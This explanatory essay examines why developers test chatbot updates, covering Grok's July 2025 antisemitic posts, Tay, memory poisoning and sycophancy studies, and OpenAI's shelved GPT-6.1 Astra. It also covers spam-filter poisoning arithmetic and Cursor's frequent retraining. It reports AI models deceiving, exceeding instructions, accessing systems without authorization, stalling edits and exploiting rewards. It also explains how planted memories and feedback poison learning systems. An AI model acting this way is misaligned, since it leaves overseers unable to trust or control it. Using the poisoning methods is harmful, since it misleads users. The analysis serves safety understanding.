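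Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, made this point about Grok on the morning of 8 July, before the worst posts were widely known. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him on a different change, which xAI had made openly. Over the 4 July weekend or just after it, the company had told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate.

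The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by putting the same questions to Grok under different instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Instructions can therefore change a model's answers a great deal in a few days, but the weights still limit how much the answers change.

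### A check on the wrong part

xAI did test its models. In the fuller copy of the statement, the company says it examines each new language model by itself, then connects it to the bot and tests the two together. This includes trying out the bot's instructions on the kinds of people found on X and having testers try to make it misbehave. The statement doesn't say whether the update of 7 July went through any of this. Testing the language model alone would have found nothing, because the language model hadn't changed.

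xAI had also had a warning in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions, promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review, and said it would publish them on GitHub. But Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct doesn't appear in the history of the published instructions. Anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July would have read a different text from the one Grok received. To predict what a bot will do, a reviewer needs the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

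### The instructions or the users?

On 9 July, Musk attributed Grok's rants to manipulation, writing that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Washington Post that the bigger question was whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, 2025).

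Users certainly tried to provoke Grok. In *No, Grok, No*, written the day after the posts, the blogger thezvi assumed that people had engineered and selected many of the examples. Users could try as often as they liked and needed only one success to get a screenshot. They could also hide instructions in their messages, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok was responding to.

But people on X had been trying to provoke Grok before 7 July, and they continued after it came back. If xAI is right, the instructions were different only during those 16 hours. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. And thezvi noted that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, reportedly behaved normally throughout. This fits xAI's claim that the fault was in the software around the public bot and not in the weights, although users may also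 have provoked the private version less.

Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the users' posts would require comparing Grok's replies to hostile and ordinary threads, each with and without the three lines. If only the combination of hostile threads and the three lines produced praise for Hitler, both were necessary. xAI ran at least part of this comparison. It says that after the repair it simulated the threads that had triggered the problem and confirmed that it was gone, but it gave no figures. If the same threads no longer produced such replies, the posts alone weren't enough to cause them. Most of the blame then belongs to the instructions, since xAI, like Microsoft before it, had to expect hostile posts.

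There are reasons not to accept xAI's account entirely. Thezvi was confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also been retraining the model. He wrote before the company blamed a different set of lines, so his objection doesn't refute its explanation, but it's still unclear why a few sentences affected this model so badly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse, given Musk's openly political plans for the bot. The old instructions may well explain the praise for Hitler, but they can't explain the shift to the right that the New York Times' tests had found by 6 July, a day before the faulty update.

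### Repairing Grok

xAI deleted the old instructions, reorganized the software that had added them, and set up more monitoring and more checks before release. It didn't need to retrain the model or restore old weights.

The bot's posts were harder to remove because people had copied them and news sites had written about them. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, and found the joke that it called itself MechaHitler. xAI responded by instructing it not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later added the words "even when asked", according to Willison. The search had brought Grok's own worst output back into its context. Repairing the software hadn't prevented this, and returning to older weights wouldn't have either.

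### Memory, the slower route

A thread on X affects a chatbot's replies only within that thread, while a note stored in its memory can affect conversations for months. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, another entry in the ATLAS catalogue, treats the two as variants of one attack, in which somebody changes a system's behaviour through the text it reads in a thread or in its persistent memory.

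The 2023 experiment on BlenderBot 2 is an early measurement of the slower variant. After getting false claims into the bot's notes by attaching them to personal remarks, Atkins and colleagues tested whether the bot would repeat them. They planted each claim five times, enough to fill all five of the notes the bot consulted before replying. They then added unrelated small talk, which produced another 60 to 70 notes, and asked about the subject as an unsuspecting user might.

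The bot repeated the false claim in 59.4% of its answers, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it. Letting the bot search the internet as well narrowed the gap to 50.8% versus 20.3%. The wording of the question also mattered. When it relied on memory alone, the bot gave false information in 84% of its answers to "What do we know about Area 51?", but in only 4% when the researchers asked directly whether the place contained aliens. Users who asked a general question would therefore have been much more likely to be misled than those who already suspected the claim and checked it.

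Atkins and colleagues suggested removing duplicate notes and letting only the owner create notes. Neither measure would stop an attacker who worded each note differently on a shared device. A filter for known falsehoods, like the one in BlenderBot 3, blocked the claims from the main experiment but let through new ones the researchers made up.

Later research has found that memory can distort answers without any attacker. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students to use a chatbot normally for two weeks. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from those conversations, and used another model to judge whether the advice ever suggested that the asker was at fault. Adding a short profile of the user, of the kind that memory features store, raised measured sycophancy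 by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4.

GPT 5.1, however, showed no significant change with either profiles or full conversations, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the conversations but not with the profiles. Part of the effect may be unrelated to the user, since Gemini and Llama also became somewhat more agreeable after reading conversations the researchers had invented. The study compares models before and after two weeks of chat, so it doesn't show how many days the change takes.

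Condensing a conversation into notes may be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used memory systems with models that reread the earlier chat. It found more sycophancy with the memory systems, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes. A plausible reason is that a summary such as "believes left-handed people are dishonest" leaves out the user's doubts and the bot's objections, so the model later treats a passing opinion as a settled fact about the person. The same concern, that models give too much weight to stored information about a user, is behind two other sets of tests, *OP-Bench* (2026) and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026).

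*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them a user's notes followed by a neutral question that deserved an objective answer. The median model failed in 97% of these cases by bending its answer towards the user's beliefs or identity. But the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also worked on models outside the search. The figure therefore shows that nearly all the models had this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often memory spoils everyday answers.

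These notes are mostly true and harmless, which makes the damage hard to repair. A user can delete a planted claim about Area 51 once somebody notices it. But if an assistant agrees too readily because its notes include the user's profession and politics, no single note is wrong, and deleting them all would also remove the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using its notes. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the 18 models, but Claude Opus 4.5 used its notes best.

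## Why developers check updates before release

Most developers of large chatbots now have some procedure for testing them. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before it flattered millions of people, and xAI had a testing procedure when Grok praised Hitler. Tay may seem the likely reason developers adopted these procedures, because it is the most famous chatbot to have gone wrong in public.

### What a new version has to pass

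Developers are selective about the user data they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but not on business customers' chats by default. Much of the data developers collect shows that users were satisfied, rather than giving the model text to imitate. Examples include a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, a heart in Meta AI, and code that a programmer keeps in Cursor.

A model trained on this material must then pass tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes some of these tests. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, manipulation of public opinion, and loss of control over a model. Severe risks include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

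OpenAI divides models into tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs a set of tests that need few resources and can be repeated often, then compares the scores with levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers evidence that takes more time and resources to gather, such as attempts by experts to make the model misbehave. It treats the result of a single test as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

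OpenAI doesn't release a model without adding more safeguards if the risk that remains after the existing ones is too high. When staff judge the risk acceptable, they write down why, and what might later make that judgement wrong.

OpenAI commits to less for updates. It says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. Under the European rules, it reviews its published risk report every six months, but it doesn't have to revise the report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

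Flattery and racist insults would not normally fall into any of the four categories, so a chatbot that behaved like Tay could pass every test in this document. To catch it, developers would need separate checks of behaviour, like those OpenAI promised after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

The document defers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework on who decides. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may give advice but have no veto. OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

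### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

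These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably do what its developer and users intended. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also improved by becoming more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Suppose someone asks a model to fetch a file it lacks permission to open. On a test that counts completed tasks, a model that finds another way in would score higher than one that gives up or asks for help. Only a separate test of whether the model respected the limit would find the fault.

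In April 2025, OpenAI had released an update because its metrics were good, despite its testers' unease. This time it held back a model despite a real gain in ability, which is the best public evidence that its checks can stop a launch. Outsiders still can't judge how strict those checks are, because OpenAI didn't say in its statement what the standard was or how far the model fell short. The company was also under unusual pressure. Its chief executive had joined calls for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. In November OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

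A check before release can't prevent harm while a developer is still training or testing a model. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training with reward signals) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. About a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training of its most advanced models. By then it had disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI was checking for things that a model might do on its own, and nothing in these accounts suggests that users had corrupted the models as they had corrupted Tay.

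### Tay's influence at Microsoft

If Tay were the reason for today's checks, we would expect the people who designed them to mention it, and developers to have changed their practices after March 2016 to address what went wrong. We would also expect developers with no particular reason to remember Tay to check less. A mention alone is weak evidence, because Tay is a convenient example for anyone who already wanted more caution.

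Microsoft's leaders have often mentioned Tay. In September 2016 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI must withstand attacks. He compared this to protecting a website from a flood of traffic, and said developers also had to resist a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the data a system learns from. This implies that users had polluted Tay's data. He also asked whether a developer should first launch a system on a different body of data "and watch", which is close to a gated release.

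Nadella still described Tay as a research prototype and said nobody had meant to launch something perfect. He complained that the media no longer distinguished prototypes from finished products, but conceded that this was fair for anything released in public. He was firmer at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that he said the company had to foresee such attacks and was working on how to test AI so that it "does not lose control".

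*Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. Scott said the resulting principles had made it easier to launch products based on OpenAI's models, because staff knew what work they had to do first. He was speaking seven years after Tay, in the week Microsoft launched a new chatbot in its search engine Bing, so he had a reason to present Tay as a lesson learned.

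Microsoft set up new bodies after Tay. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* traces them to an article Nadella wrote about three months after the launch. In 2017 the company created Aether, a committee with members from engineering, sales and research. The committee could only advise, so in 2018 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI to set and enforce policy. Staff had to refer sensitive projects for review, including any that might harm users psychologically.

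The timing fits, but the link to Tay is ITPro's own. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, doesn't mention the bot in any of the remarks ITPro quotes. The change was also slow, with most of Microsoft's AI policies still in a pilot phase in 2020, four years after Tay.

Microsoft had learned from Tay to release a chatbot more slowly. It let people into the new Bing gradually from a waiting list, much as Nadella's question in 2016 suggested. Within days, the bot had threatened some users and, in a long conversation, declared its love for a host of the podcast on which Scott had talked about Tay. Microsoft's tests had again missed how a bot would behave with people who kept pushing it, and on 17 February 2023 the company limited conversations to five exchanges.

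Microsoft already tested its products before release when it made Tay, though Tay may have changed what the company looked for in a chatbot. Tay itself had gone through user studies and stress tests. Microsoft's wider system of security checks dates back to Code Red, a computer worm that exploited a one-line programming error in the company's web server software in 2001. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002, 14 years before Tay, and paired its programmers with security experts to fix known bugs. This grew into a set of checks called the Security Development Lifecycle. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and 122 organizations, including Google and Facebook, came to use some form of it.

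### Security staff and the ATLAS catalogue

Tay seems to have had a more direct influence on people who defend AI systems against attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organizations about attacks on machine learning and asked which attack would hurt their organization most. Ten organizations chose data poisoning, the most common answer, and six chose model theft, the next most common.

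The researchers suggest that companies chose poisoning "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial technology company's answer supports this, since it said it feared an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". Otherwise the explanation is a guess by people from Microsoft, which made Tay. Even without Tay, poisoning would have been a reasonable choice for any company whose product learned from customers.

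Fear of poisoning had not led to much action. Of the 28 organizations, 25 gave a usable answer, and only three of those said they secured their machine learning systems. Six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said the subject looked "futuristic" compared with ordinary malware. Most of the organizations worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where one would expect extra care.

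Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on AI, built on one that MITRE already kept for ordinary computer attacks. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced such a catalogue within the year, on 22 October. Microsoft made the catalogue, called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with MITRE and contributors from 11 organizations. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the matrix. The matrix later became ATLAS, which MITRE was still revising in May 2026.

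ATLAS is the clearest link between Tay and something that security teams use today. That link depends on the unproven belief that users poisoned Tay's training data. Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* also presents Tay as an early example of data poisoning. Testing a model before release is a sensible precaution even if Tay is a doubtful example, but ATLAS is a reference work and doesn't require it.

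### Developers with other reasons

The best evidence that Tay influenced developers outside Microsoft is Meta's paper on BlenderBot 3, which cites Tay as a warning and explains that the model would learn in batches. Meta also had practical reasons for using batches. The same team had already retrained the chatbots in its role-playing game in rounds, and updating 175 billion weights after each conversation would have been very difficult.

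OpenAI's framework doesn't mention Tay. It credits risk-management standards from ISO and the American standards institute NIST, new laws, and a proposal by the independent evaluator METR for developers to tie their safeguards to what their models can do. The ISO and NIST standards cover AI risks in general, and NIST's includes harmful bias. But OpenAI's framework covers only severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which have little to do with a rude chatbot. Someone at OpenAI may still have had Tay in mind without writing it down.

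Some developers were also careful before Tay existed. Cleverbot's operator was filtering users' lines by 2015. The bot's replies came straight from its users, so the need for a filter was clear even without Tay's example.

Tay therefore probably made companies, especially Microsoft, more alert to hostile users and gave them a familiar name for the danger. It is a much weaker explanation for why they keep a model's weights fixed between releases and test each new version. They would have done both for several other reasons even if Microsoft had never launched Tay.

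### Forgetting, testing, cost and privacy

One of these causes is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 after teaching a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. After a single round of practice at adding two, the network could no longer add one properly.

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both set to 5. It answers an old question by adding them, and the correct answer is 10. It answers a new question with the second weight alone, and the correct answer is 1. If a developer trains it only on the new question, the second weight falls to 1. The model then answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one drops from 10 to 6.

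Training on the two questions together would produce weights of 9 and 1, which give both correct answers. Developers therefore often mix old examples into new training data, which is easier when they collect a batch first. They also have to retest the old skills, because results on the new question don't show whether those skills were damaged. The skills a model can lose include manners and caution, as the *SafeAnchor* experiments showed.

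A developer also needs a version that stays the same while people test it. Suppose the current chatbot gives one hostile reply in a thousand and a new version gives two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 23,500 replies from each version. If the weights changed after every conversation, those replies would come from thousands of slightly different models, and the public would be using yet another by the time anyone had read them. Live trials also need fixed versions. Meta compared each new version of its character chatbots with the current one for a week, which would make no sense if both kept changing.

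Developers also check updates because training can be expensive. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A company that spends this much has good reason to check the data before training, save snapshots during it, and test the finished model. If it releases a new model every few months, two more weeks of testing also add little to the total cost. This argument is weaker for smaller updates, which cost far less to train.

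Privacy law slows the process further. A developer needs a legal basis for training on people's messages, and it has to remove personal details before training because removing them from the weights afterwards is very hard. Scatter Lab learned this when it had to discard Lee Luda's whole database and model. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to, and it began training only in May 2025. The regulator was concerned about people's rights over what they had written, whether or not it was offensive.

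### Poisoned spam filters

Researchers worried about hostile training data before Tay. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. They showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

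An attacker sends junk mail full of ordinary words. The user or the filter correctly marks it as spam, and the filter then learns that those words are typical of spam. Soon it starts to hide legitimate mail that contains them.

A simplified version of the filter's arithmetic shows why so few messages are enough. Let *s* be the share of spam messages that contain a word, and *h* the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's spam score is

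*s* / (*s* + *h*).

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's surname, Kowalski, occurs in five of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. The name's score is zero. An attacker then adds 100 spam messages containing it, about 1% of the total. This raises *s* to 100/5,100, or 1.96%, while *h* stays at 0.1%, so the score rises to 95%.

A common word is harder to corrupt. If "invoice" occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 9% to 23%. But most words are rare, and an attacker can put thousands of them in one message. Someone bidding for a contract could also choose words likely to occur in a rival's offer, so that the customer never sees that offer.

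Eight years before Tay, Nelson and colleagues published a defence that resembles a gated update. It trains the spam filter with and without a new message, compares the two versions on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if it does too much harm. A developer who had read the paper would have known that the public can poison a learning system and that testing a change before accepting it helps. Microsoft ran one of the world's largest email services, so it had good reason to know about attacks on spam filters.

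### What the law requires

The law now also requires some developers to check updates. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, education or medical devices. If these systems keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires their makers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

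A program that ranks job applicants might learn from the employer's hiring decisions. If it starts with a slight bias against people over 50, an employer who follows its advice will hire fewer of them. The program will then learn from those decisions to rank older applicants even lower, so the bias grows without anyone attacking the program. Under Article 15(4), the developer would have to take measures against this, for example by leaving decisions that merely followed the program's ranking out of the training data.

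A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a strict reading could require a new assessment every time the system learned something important. The maker of the hiring program, for example, could state that it will retrain the program every month on new decisions and keep differences between age groups within a certain limit. Retraining within that plan would not require a new assessment, but adding an analysis of applicants' faces would.

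The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A chatbot that only makes conversation is not normally high-risk, so these two articles wouldn't have applied to Tay. The large models behind today's chatbots come under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI (2026) says it published its framework because of those rules and a Californian law.

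The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar solution for medical software. Since the 1970s, American law has required makers of medical devices to get clearance for significant changes. When the FDA published its first proposals for AI that learns in 2019, the products it had cleared typically had "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. A manufacturer who wanted to improve such a product might have to apply again for each new version.

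In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the agency's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and to do no worse than the old one on images from older scanners. Under the plan, the company can release the new version without another application only if it meets both requirements.

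Both sets of rules thus permit continual learning in steps that a developer has planned and can test. Software companies checked updates long before these rules existed, so the rules can't have started the practice, but they do make it harder to abandon. The rules grew out of older product safety law, and the FDA would have worried about medical devices that change without notice even if chatbots had never insulted people.

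### A new version every few hours

Most of these practical reasons are strongest when training is slow and expensive. If developers checked updates only because training is slow, we would expect a company that trains a new version several times a day to drop the checks.

Cursor works at that speed with two models. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with one key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of what people accept and reject. Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and trains on how programmers respond to them. Cursor says this is unusual, because most other providers release a new model only every few months. Releasing a version and collecting its data took between an hour and a half and two hours.

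Tab has to learn when to keep quiet as well as what to suggest. Cursor gives the example of a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion earns a positive average reward only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The average reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, so the model learns to show suggestions like the first and withhold those like the second. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

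Composer, the second model, does larger jobs such as editing several files and running commands. Jackson and colleagues want to update it every five hours because feedback is most useful to the version that received it. A complaint about a mistake the model no longer makes teaches it little. They also found the feedback noisy, so each update needs a large batch to make progress, which is a reason not to learn from one conversation at a time, even for a company that wants frequent updates.

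The gains were modest in live comparisons with Composer 1.5. The model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

Cursor tests each version before release, partly with its own CursorBench, even at a pace of up to 1,750 versions a year. It does so because the new weights may be worse than the old ones "in unexpected ways", which is the ordinary worry about losing what already worked. Cursor has no history of a public scandal, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention Tay. Cursor's practice therefore counts against the idea that developers test only because their models take months to train, and against the idea that they test because they remember Tay.

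Developers can't give each version a week-long user trial or send it to outside experts when the next one is due in five hours. Automated tests have to catch most problems, and staff must find the rest by watching the model in use. Cursor discovered by watching Composer in use that it was asking questions to avoid risky edits. Without a correction, the share of requests in which it edited any code would have fallen steeply.

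Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on live use has more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real customers who need working code complain, and each complaint helps the company find the flaw. This is a good argument for programming, where bad work usually breaks something. It is weaker for conversation, since many of GPT-4o's users liked being flattered. It may also become weaker for programming as models take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users of their model to return only every few hours to judge the result, though they think this feedback will be clearer.

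Among the largest companies, Meta has come closest to this way of working, with a new version of its character chatbots about every five weeks. That gave its human reviewers time to try to make each version misbehave. Cursor's published checks test for a loss of programming ability, and Jackson and colleagues describe no defence against customers who give dishonest feedback. Hillel and colleagues used such feedback to teach a much smaller model insecure programming habits. Customers who keep insecure code may not notice the flaw for months, and by then Cursor could have released hundreds of newer versions of its model.
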